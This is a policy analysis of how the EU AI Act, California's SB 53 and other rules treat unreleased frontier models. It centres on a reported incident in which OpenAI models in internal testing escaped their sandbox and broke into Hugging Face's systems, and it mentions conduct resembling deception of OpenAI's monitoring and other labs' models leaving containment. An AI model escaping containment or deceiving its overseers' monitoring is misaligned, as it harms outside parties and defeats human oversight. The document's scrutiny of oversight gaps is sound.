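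*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends a compute threshold as a first filter that should trigger notification and closer examination, with later tests determining which safeguards apply. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. The EU's arrangement is closer to this than California's, because the Commission can change the threshold and designate a model below it. In SB 53's findings, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, California's legislators warned that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation, but they did not mention frontier models that the definition would miss.

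California may drop its legal threshold. In November 2026, a state report recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, backed by independent testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That would need new legislation. The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. It stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

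## Do the rules cover models in testing or used only inside the company?

A developer may have few legal duties for a model until it releases it, even if the model exceeds every compute threshold. In the EU, most duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and the AI Act excludes much of the earlier testing. California's SB 53 does cover unreleased models, but a developer usually has to report an incident only if somebody is hurt. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing gained access to another company's systems, and California said SB 53 did not require a report.

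A model can do harm before anyone can buy it. Its developer may hold it for months while thieves try to steal it, testers push it to its limits, and staff use it with fewer safeguards than customers would get. The unreleased model is often also the company's most capable. Ziosi and colleagues want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and most of that research would happen inside companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) noted, while the bill was still before the legislature, that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

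### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This mostly helps universities, because a company that plans to sell its model has another purpose. Article 2(8) matters more to frontier developers. It excludes research, testing and development on any model before the developer places it on the market, except testing in real-world conditions.

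The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese news site, calls this wording fatal, arguing that the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report serious incidents all apply only if the model is on the market.

The exception for real-world testing may not apply when a model escapes from a test. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A company whose model escapes by accident has not set up such a trial, even though the escape has real-world effects.

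However, a company can place a model on the market without selling it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Suppose Northgate keeps its new model, Heron 3, in-house. If it uses Heron 3 to screen job applicants in Paris, the Act's duties should apply. If its engineers use Heron 3 to write code for a chatbot that Europeans pay for, Northgate could argue that this use isn't essential because the chatbot would exist anyway. Using Heron 3 to help design Heron 4 is even harder to classify, and it may be the riskiest of these uses. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act.

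The Code of Practice goes further than the Act's exclusions suggest. Its signatories promise to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, with lighter tests at set points. Under the guidelines, that life starts with the main training run. Signatories also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, within five days, even if nobody was injured. But the Code is voluntary, so if Article 2(8) puts a test outside the Act, the Commission may struggle to fine a company for breaking a promise about that test.

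### What California counts as an incident

SB 53 takes a different approach. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" whether or not it has released the model, and the state's reporting form has to ask whether the incident involved internal use. The definition has four clauses, according to AGORA's copy of the text:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
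2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

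Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. If a thief steals Heron 3's weights and hasn't used them yet, Northgate need not report the theft. Northgate also need not report that Heron 3 has escaped onto the internet if it has harmed nobody, unless it deceived Northgate while escaping.

This also weakens the law's emergency provision. A developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it has injured somebody, so the law, read literally, often doesn't require an urgent warning until after the first injury.

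### The separate duty on internal use

Large developers have a separate duty to deal with the risks of using their own models. Their frameworks must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a word that the law doesn't define. (OpenAI's own framework covers internal use only "in some cases".)

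Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office may show them only to staff who need them. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly anonymised report on critical safety incidents, but that report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries.

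The duty is useful because the state may hear about a dangerous model before the public can use it. But Northgate can meet the duty while disclosing very little, because it writes the assessment and the summary and can also set the schedule. If Heron 3 breaks into another company in January, Northgate could send a summary in March that rates the general risk of such break-ins as low. Leaving out the January event might make the summary misleading, which the law forbids, but the office could object only if it knew about the event.

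| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing inside the company | Article 2(8) excludes it, but the Code's signatories promise to assess risks | Framework applies; report an incident if it meets one of the four clauses |
| Everyday use by staff | Covered if essential to a product or service, or if it affects people's rights | As above, plus regular summaries of any risk assessments |
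| Release to customers | All duties for the model's class apply | As above, plus a public report on the model |

### The Hugging Face event

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed some days later that its models were involved. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported at the time that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state.

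Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, later agreed. He told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

This reading is clearly right for three of the four clauses. The intruders targeted Hugging Face's systems, so the clause on access to a frontier model's weights doesn't apply, and that clause also requires an injury. The damage fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but the clause on loss of control didn't require a report because it covers only incidents "causing death or bodily injury".

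The deception clause is more open to argument. It excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking ability. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, after Snow had spoken, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research described conduct that looks like deception of OpenAI's monitoring. If it was, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether the conduct showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase that no court has interpreted. The Office of Emergency Services did not address this point in its statement to Mission Local, but said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

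OpenAI would also have had no duty to report if every model involved was below the compute threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the event when California did not require it. But a company that discloses voluntarily also decides how much to disclose. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

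In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents took over a German website. Mission Local, which relayed that report, says SB 53 did not cover this incident either and that OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment.

Other companies had similar incidents. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face event in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta disclosed an incident soon afterwards. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The fact that a company had not disclosed an incident by July was therefore poor evidence that its tests had stayed contained.

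### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier, to models in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the change would require developers to monitor such models for potentially serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that might "bypass a third party’s security controls and compromise the third party’s confidential information". OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

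The proposal would improve the law by having no injury requirement and by covering models still in training. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through training might not count yet.

The definition would still miss a lot:

- The word "and" means that a model has to threaten both security controls and confidential information. A model that broke into a hospital's network and shut it down without reading anything might not qualify. Nor might one that only defaced a website.
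- The victim has to be a third party. A model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring would be outside the definition, though the proposed cybersecurity requirements might deal with some of this.
- It covers only hacking, so a test that went wrong in a biology laboratory would not count.
- It asks for monitoring, which by itself tells the state nothing. Legislators would also have to require a report and drop the injury requirement for these incidents.

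*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites one expert's view that the change could protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Protecting its lead may well be part of the motive, but a self-interested proposal can still be good. A better reason to criticise the proposal is that its definition is narrow, fitting the incident OpenAI had just had and not many others.

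### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. In July, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it had several ways to trigger the state's involvement.

He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. This included incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in at a model-hosting company did not make mass casualties more likely.

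It's much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the event. The bill required safety measures before training, the ability to shut a model down, and yearly outside audits. An auditor might have noticed weak containment or approved it. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the hack, so the state can do more than wait for incident reports.

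### The Commission's inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, both told the European Commission about their incidents before these became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. In August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

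The AI Office then sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, Constantin reported in October, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

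The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. Some lawyers say it puts these tests outside the Commission's authority because they took place during development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

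OpenAI's defence under Article 2(8) may depend on which models took part. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If it was on sale in the EU, OpenAI's duties for that model had already begun, and Article 2(8) would be a weak defence. A company would have a stronger defence if an unreleased model had done the same thing alone, although that model may be more dangerous than the released one.

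### The case for leaving research out

There are good reasons to exclude research. A developer has to know whether its model can hack before deciding how to protect the public, and it can only find out by letting the model try. If each test brought paperwork and possible fines, companies might test less. Developers also create many experimental versions that they soon discard, and writing a full risk report on each would waste time. A model that stays inside the company can't hurt the public, so a safety law would add little protection.

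The Hugging Face event undermines only the last of these arguments. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this test and had not agreed to take part in it, yet it suffered some of the harm. The public's safety had depended on the test environment, and no rule in force required OpenAI to tell California that the environment had failed.

The case for freedom to test is as strong as before. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability, as a responsible developer should, and a law that discouraged such tests would make everyone less safe. But legislators can protect testing without exempting harm to outsiders. American laboratories may study dangerous germs without approval to sell anything, but they must report a release outside containment. An equivalent rule for AI would leave contained tests alone and require a report when a model reaches someone else's systems. The Office of Emergency Services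 reasonably argues that it doesn't need to hear about every security lapse at an AI company. This rule would not overwhelm the office with reports, because models have so far rarely broken into other businesses on their own.

### A bargain in California, probably an oversight in Europe

California's gap came from a deliberate bargain, in which a narrower duty to report incidents was one of the concessions to the bill's opponents. In a 2025 press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener listed major cyberattacks and loss of control of a model among the incidents companies would have to report. The July 2025 draft also covered theft of a model's weights that could lead to safety risks. On 5 September an amendment limited this to thefts that caused injury or death, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

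Wiener's communications director said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for which edit. Legislators may not have pictured this exact incident, but an earlier version of the bill covered incidents of this type, and they dropped that coverage to get a law passed. They also had an alternative in New York's bill, which at the time covered events that showed an increased risk of critical harm even if nobody had been hurt.

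The EU's exclusion looks more like an oversight. Legislators clearly meant to protect research, but they refused to exempt tests in real-world conditions, which suggests they wanted the Act to apply once a test could affect outsiders. They probably didn't foresee a laboratory test that would reach outsiders by accident.

There is little sign that OpenAI abused either gap when handling the Hugging Face event. It had opposed both California bills and so had some part in the politics behind the weaker law, but it made the event public and informed the Commission. The German incident is harder to judge. If Reuters is right, OpenAI's agents harmed an outsider in May and the company said nothing publicly for months, as SB 53 allowed.

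## How have exclusions in other AI rules and standards been used?

Frontier AI laws are too new to show how companies will use the exceptions in them, but some other AI rules have a longer record. Since 2023, New York City employers have decided for themselves whether a city law covers their hiring software, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide it doesn't. American federal agencies have made similar decisions about their own AI since 2024. They can now use a formal waiver but hardly ever do, probably because it is easier to decide that the duty never applied.

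### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software every year for differences by race and sex, publish the audit, and tell applicants about the software. The employer may keep using a tool that the audit shows to be biased, although other discrimination laws still apply.

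The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use the same program to score applicants. One counts the score for 40% of its decision, an interview for 30% and a written test for 30%, so it needs an audit. The other counts the score for 30% and the interview and test for 35% each, so it doesn't. The first employer could escape the law by changing its weights, which applicants can't see.

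An employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it files nothing. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, only 267 of those employers had open jobs in the city at the time, and they accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then asked employers to correct any errors.

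Wright and colleagues say that nobody can tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use the kind of tool the law covers, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had the audit done and kept it private. They use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

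The published audits were suspiciously good. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. The tools may be fair, but an employer whose auditor finds a ratio of 0.7 has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it and leave the audit unpublished.

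That decision may also be cheaper. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they knew of by November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* and found only 44 reports. These few published audits therefore can't show whether hiring software in New York is fair.

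The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants who never received a notice don't know they have anything to complain about. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, according to the guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), while the department had found one.

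So some of the silence probably hid breaches that a more careful regulator could have spotted, although the 17 were only potential breaches. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The department has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

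The law needed some limit, since few people would want an audit of interview-scheduling software. Wright and colleagues also say that regulators commonly let companies judge whether a rule applies to them. The problem in New York is that the limit depends on how heavily the employer privately weighs the tool's output, and the employer doesn't have to record its decision. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that the law at first covered most automated hiring tools and that its drafters narrowed it at a late stage.

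### Declaring a listed use "not high-risk" in the EU

The EU's AI Act deals with the same problem by making the company write its reason down. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and scoring people for credit, and providers of these systems take on heavy duties. Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare a listed system not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to anyone's health, safety or rights. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

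- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they would do a job, is always high-risk.

Suppose Northgate sells software to recruiters. It can use the exception for a version that files applications by job number, which is a narrow procedural task, but not for one that ranks applicants by predicted performance, which is profiling. A version that writes a half-page summary of each CV is harder to classify. Northgate would call this preparatory work, but a recruiter with 400 applications may read only the summaries, and a summary that describes someone as "a weak fit" is already an evaluation.

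Northgate must document its assessment before it sells the product, give the document to regulators if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the wording of these requirements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the entry also had to name the condition the provider relied on and summarise its grounds.

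In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission proposed removing the registration requirement for systems declared not high-risk and keeping only the private document. The Commission argued that registering a system that poses no significant risk is a disproportionate burden. The EU's data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that the change would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exception when they shouldn't. The Council of the EU restored the requirement in its negotiating position in March 2026.

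Parliament adopted the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) says that the text changes the registration requirement, but the duty to register remains.

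The data protection authorities had the better argument. A provider that has already documented its assessment can copy the main points into a form with little effort. Without the form, outsiders wouldn't know that the provider had made a decision at all, as in New York. The Commission also needs to know who relies on which condition. Under Article 6(7), it must delete any of the four conditions if concrete evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people, and it would struggle to find that evidence without that information. Registration still misses providers that think their product isn't on the Annex III list, because they have nothing to register.

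There is no record of use yet. The Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The Commission was due to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. In July it had only a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### Extensions and waivers in American federal agencies

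American federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI, which provide much more data. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has issued two memoranda that set minimum safeguards for riskier uses. The Biden administration's memorandum of March 2024, M-24-10, covered AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to put the safeguards in place by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or waived a particular requirement.

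By 16 December 2024, US federal agencies had identified 227 AI uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of these had received extensions of up to a year, according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024), a page on the government's CIO.gov site. Agencies most often asked for more time to arrange independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. In reviewing requests, the Office of Management and Budget considered why the agency was late, how it would manage the risks in the meantime, and whether turning the AI off would interrupt a critical service.

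Agencies kept adding entries, and the total reached 351 uses by late January, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). If OMB granted no more extensions in between, the share of uses with one fell to about 59%. Eight months was also a short time to organise independent evaluations across a whole government. But an extension that covers nine in ten uses, or even six in ten, is more like a new deadline than an exception.

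The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply. An agency whose extension would have run out in December 2025 gained four more months. The new safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. An agency can ask for a waiver from the safeguards for a high-impact use, or it can say that it doesn't consider the use high-impact.

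To waive a safeguard, an agency's chief AI officer must determine in writing that it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision and must renew it every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires the officer to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and the agency to publish a summary with the justification. If the agency keeps its use of the AI secret, it must still publish the number of requirements it waived.

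Hardly any agencies have used the waiver. When the April deadline passed, FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes one waiver, from the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory for lessons learned. According to the inventory entry, the department waived the independent review and told OMB. FedScoop quotes no reason. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool apparently didn't need a waiver.

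Reclassification was far more common. In the 2025 inventory, agencies judged that 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they fall in categories that OMB presumes to be, and accepted 445 others as high-impact. Around the April deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records system, and the Department of Energy removed it from two Microsoft Copilot products. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four uses from deployed to retired or pre-deployment. This also exempted them, although agencies are supposed to withdraw non-compliant tools under the memorandum.

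Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories. Of the uses that had the stricter label, agencies kept it on 175 and removed it from 32. Those 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, as well as software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Agencies added the stricter label to eight uses.

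Agencies therefore kept the label about 85% of the time, which doesn't suggest wholesale evasion. Some of the reclassified products also look harmless, such as an office assistant that drafts emails. The threat-sorting software is more worrying because, although an FBI agent makes the final decision about each report, the reports that the software ranks lowest may wait a long time for that decision.

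Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the "principal basis" definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test is easier to check, but it would cover much more software, including some that hardly matters.

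Agencies that label an AI use high-impact don't always show that they have the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. The other 429 don't necessarily lack one, because OMB requires the information only for fully deployed uses, and an agency may have a safeguard but leave its field empty. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, later filled in all the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

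### Ready-made reasons for hiring software

In August 2026 the federal government's personnel office advised agencies on when AI used in hiring is not high-impact. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, says that even software that scores and ranks applicants is typically not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the record and can justify the result from it. The memo includes model tick-box wording for the determination and a sample justification for a waiver.

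Under the memo, human approval alone doesn't take a use out of the high-impact category. The agency must still treat the use as high-impact if the official's reasons merely repeat the software's, or if officials approve its output without checking the underlying documents. In the model wording, the agency also gives specific facts about how it works, which is more than a New York employer has to write down.

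The condition for the exclusion conflicts with the reason for buying the software. If 500 people apply for a job and an official spends ten minutes on each file, the review takes more than 83 hours, or about two working weeks. This saves the official little time, whereas reading the summaries and sampling a few files saves a lot but fails the condition for most of the applicants. The memo also urges agencies to speed up hiring, so officials will be under pressure to sample, while the determination on file still describes a full review.

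### ISO/IEC 42001: every exclusion on a list

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company that wants a certificate pays an outside body to audit it. The standard's Annex A has 38 controls, or specific safeguards, according to the consultancy RiskProfs. In a document called a statement of applicability, the company marks each control as applicable or not and justifies its answer. The software company Sprinto gives the example of a company that leaves out a control because it doesn't build models and only uses low-risk ones from somebody else.

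This is tidier than Local Law 144 because a company can't leave a control out by saying nothing. But the company also chooses which products and departments the certificate covers, and that choice can make an exclusion true. Suppose Northgate certifies only the team that runs its customer-service chatbot. The team gets a finished model from Northgate's research department, which is outside the certificate. Part of its statement might read:

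| Control | Applicable? | Northgate's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the system's effects on people | Yes | Customers rely on the chatbot's answers |
| Keep event logs | Yes | Needed to investigate complaints |
| Record where training data came from | No | The team does not train models |

The last reason is accurate for the chatbot team but makes no sense for Northgate as a whole, because its research department trains the model. A good auditor might object, or insist that the team treat the research department as a supplier and check its data. But if the auditor accepts the boundary, Northgate can advertise a genuine certificate even though nobody has examined how it trains its models.

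Certificates differ in how much they cover. Amazon's cloud business announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, which lets customers use AI models from several companies. Microsoft's certificate, announced in March 2025, covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Anthropic announced a certificate for its AI management system in January 2025, which sounds broader than a list of products. Starting with a few products is a sensible way to adopt a new standard, and companies often add more later. But a customer told only that a company "is certified" learns very little, and has to read the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability. SAP, the German software company, publishes its statement, but companies don't have to.

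ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good research on whether certified companies behave differently. Older ISO standards work in much the same way, and the evidence on them is mixed. Boiral (2007) studied Canadian industrial organisations certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard, and found that much of the activity was ceremonial. Employees prepared paperwork for the auditors and otherwise paid little attention to it, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Potoski and Prakash (2005), however, found that certified American plants complied better with environmental law than comparable uncertified plants.

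Both findings can be right, because companies seem to vary in how seriously they take a certificate. Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed Chinese companies certified under ISO 9000, a family of quality standards, and found that they were more likely to use the standard in daily work when their customers cared about it, monitored them and could punish them for falling short. Northgate's larger customers could apply similar pressure by asking why the certificate leaves out the research department. But they would mostly ask about the quality of a chatbot, and would have less reason to ask whether the model behind it could help somebody build a weapon.

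## What do frontier companies exclude in their own safety frameworks?

A frontier AI company writes its own safety framework, so it can leave out a risk, a model or a type of attacker without anyone else's approval. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger, and Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security against theft had to withstand. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short. The companies had respectable reasons for some of these changes, but they alone decided whether those reasons were good enough.

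OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties, and is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. But SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under that law, so California would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

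### Risks left out

The table shows which risks each company's framework covers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and those companies may have changed their frameworks since.

| | OpenAI Preparedness | OpenAI Governance | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
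| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Research only | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Named, no risk levels | No | Yes | No | No |
| Self-improvement or loss of control | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these five criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It said it would deal with persuasion by banning political manipulation and investigating misuse, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

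That is partly convincing, because a test before release can show that a model writes persuasive text but not that anyone will use the model to run a propaganda campaign. The last criterion is less convincing, because lies that slowly wore down trust in elections might not meet it until the damage was irreversible, when tracking the danger would no longer help.

The EU's Code of Practice doesn't let a signatory declare manipulation irrelevant, so OpenAI's Governance Framework includes it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk levels for it, although it sets three for each of the other risks. According to METR's extract, the Code calls for measurable levels for every identified risk. OpenAI may have supplied them in the fuller version for the AI Office, so their absence from the public summary doesn't prove a breach.

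OpenAI gave a better reason for moving nuclear weapons from its tracked dangers to its research list. The necessary expertise is classified and the materials are hard to obtain, so a company can't study the danger fully on its own. As substitutes for tracking, OpenAI said it was training its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons and planned to consult American security officials.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four danger thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that might sabotage its developer's work, and one concerns AI that automates research. None covers cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, both of which METR had listed for the 2025 version. Anthropic says it limits the policy to its most central measures and addresses additional legal requirements in separate documents. It may therefore be doing a lot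 to address hacking without describing it in this policy.

Most companies don't explain such omissions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 above 10% for justifying their exclusions. The Canadian company Cohere did explain why it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, saying that research on them was immature. But immature research only makes the size of a risk uncertain, which hardly justifies excluding it.

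### What the model is compared with

In the dishonest version of Northgate's story, the invented company made its model look harmless by comparing it with an earlier model that was nearly as dangerous. OpenAI's biological threshold prevents this by measuring a model's help against "tools available in 2021", so models released since then can't make a new one look safer. Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on novel weapons.

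Meta's threshold, as quoted by METR, depends on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor already sells a model that gives the same help, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable the catastrophe. Meta may not read the word that way, but setting a fixed date for the comparison would rule out the argument.

### Models and uses left out

The Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. SB 53 imposes a broader duty, which covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general. If an OpenAI employee used an unreleased model to design a weapon, the model would be obeying its user without getting around oversight, so the Governance Framework, read literally, would not cover this case.

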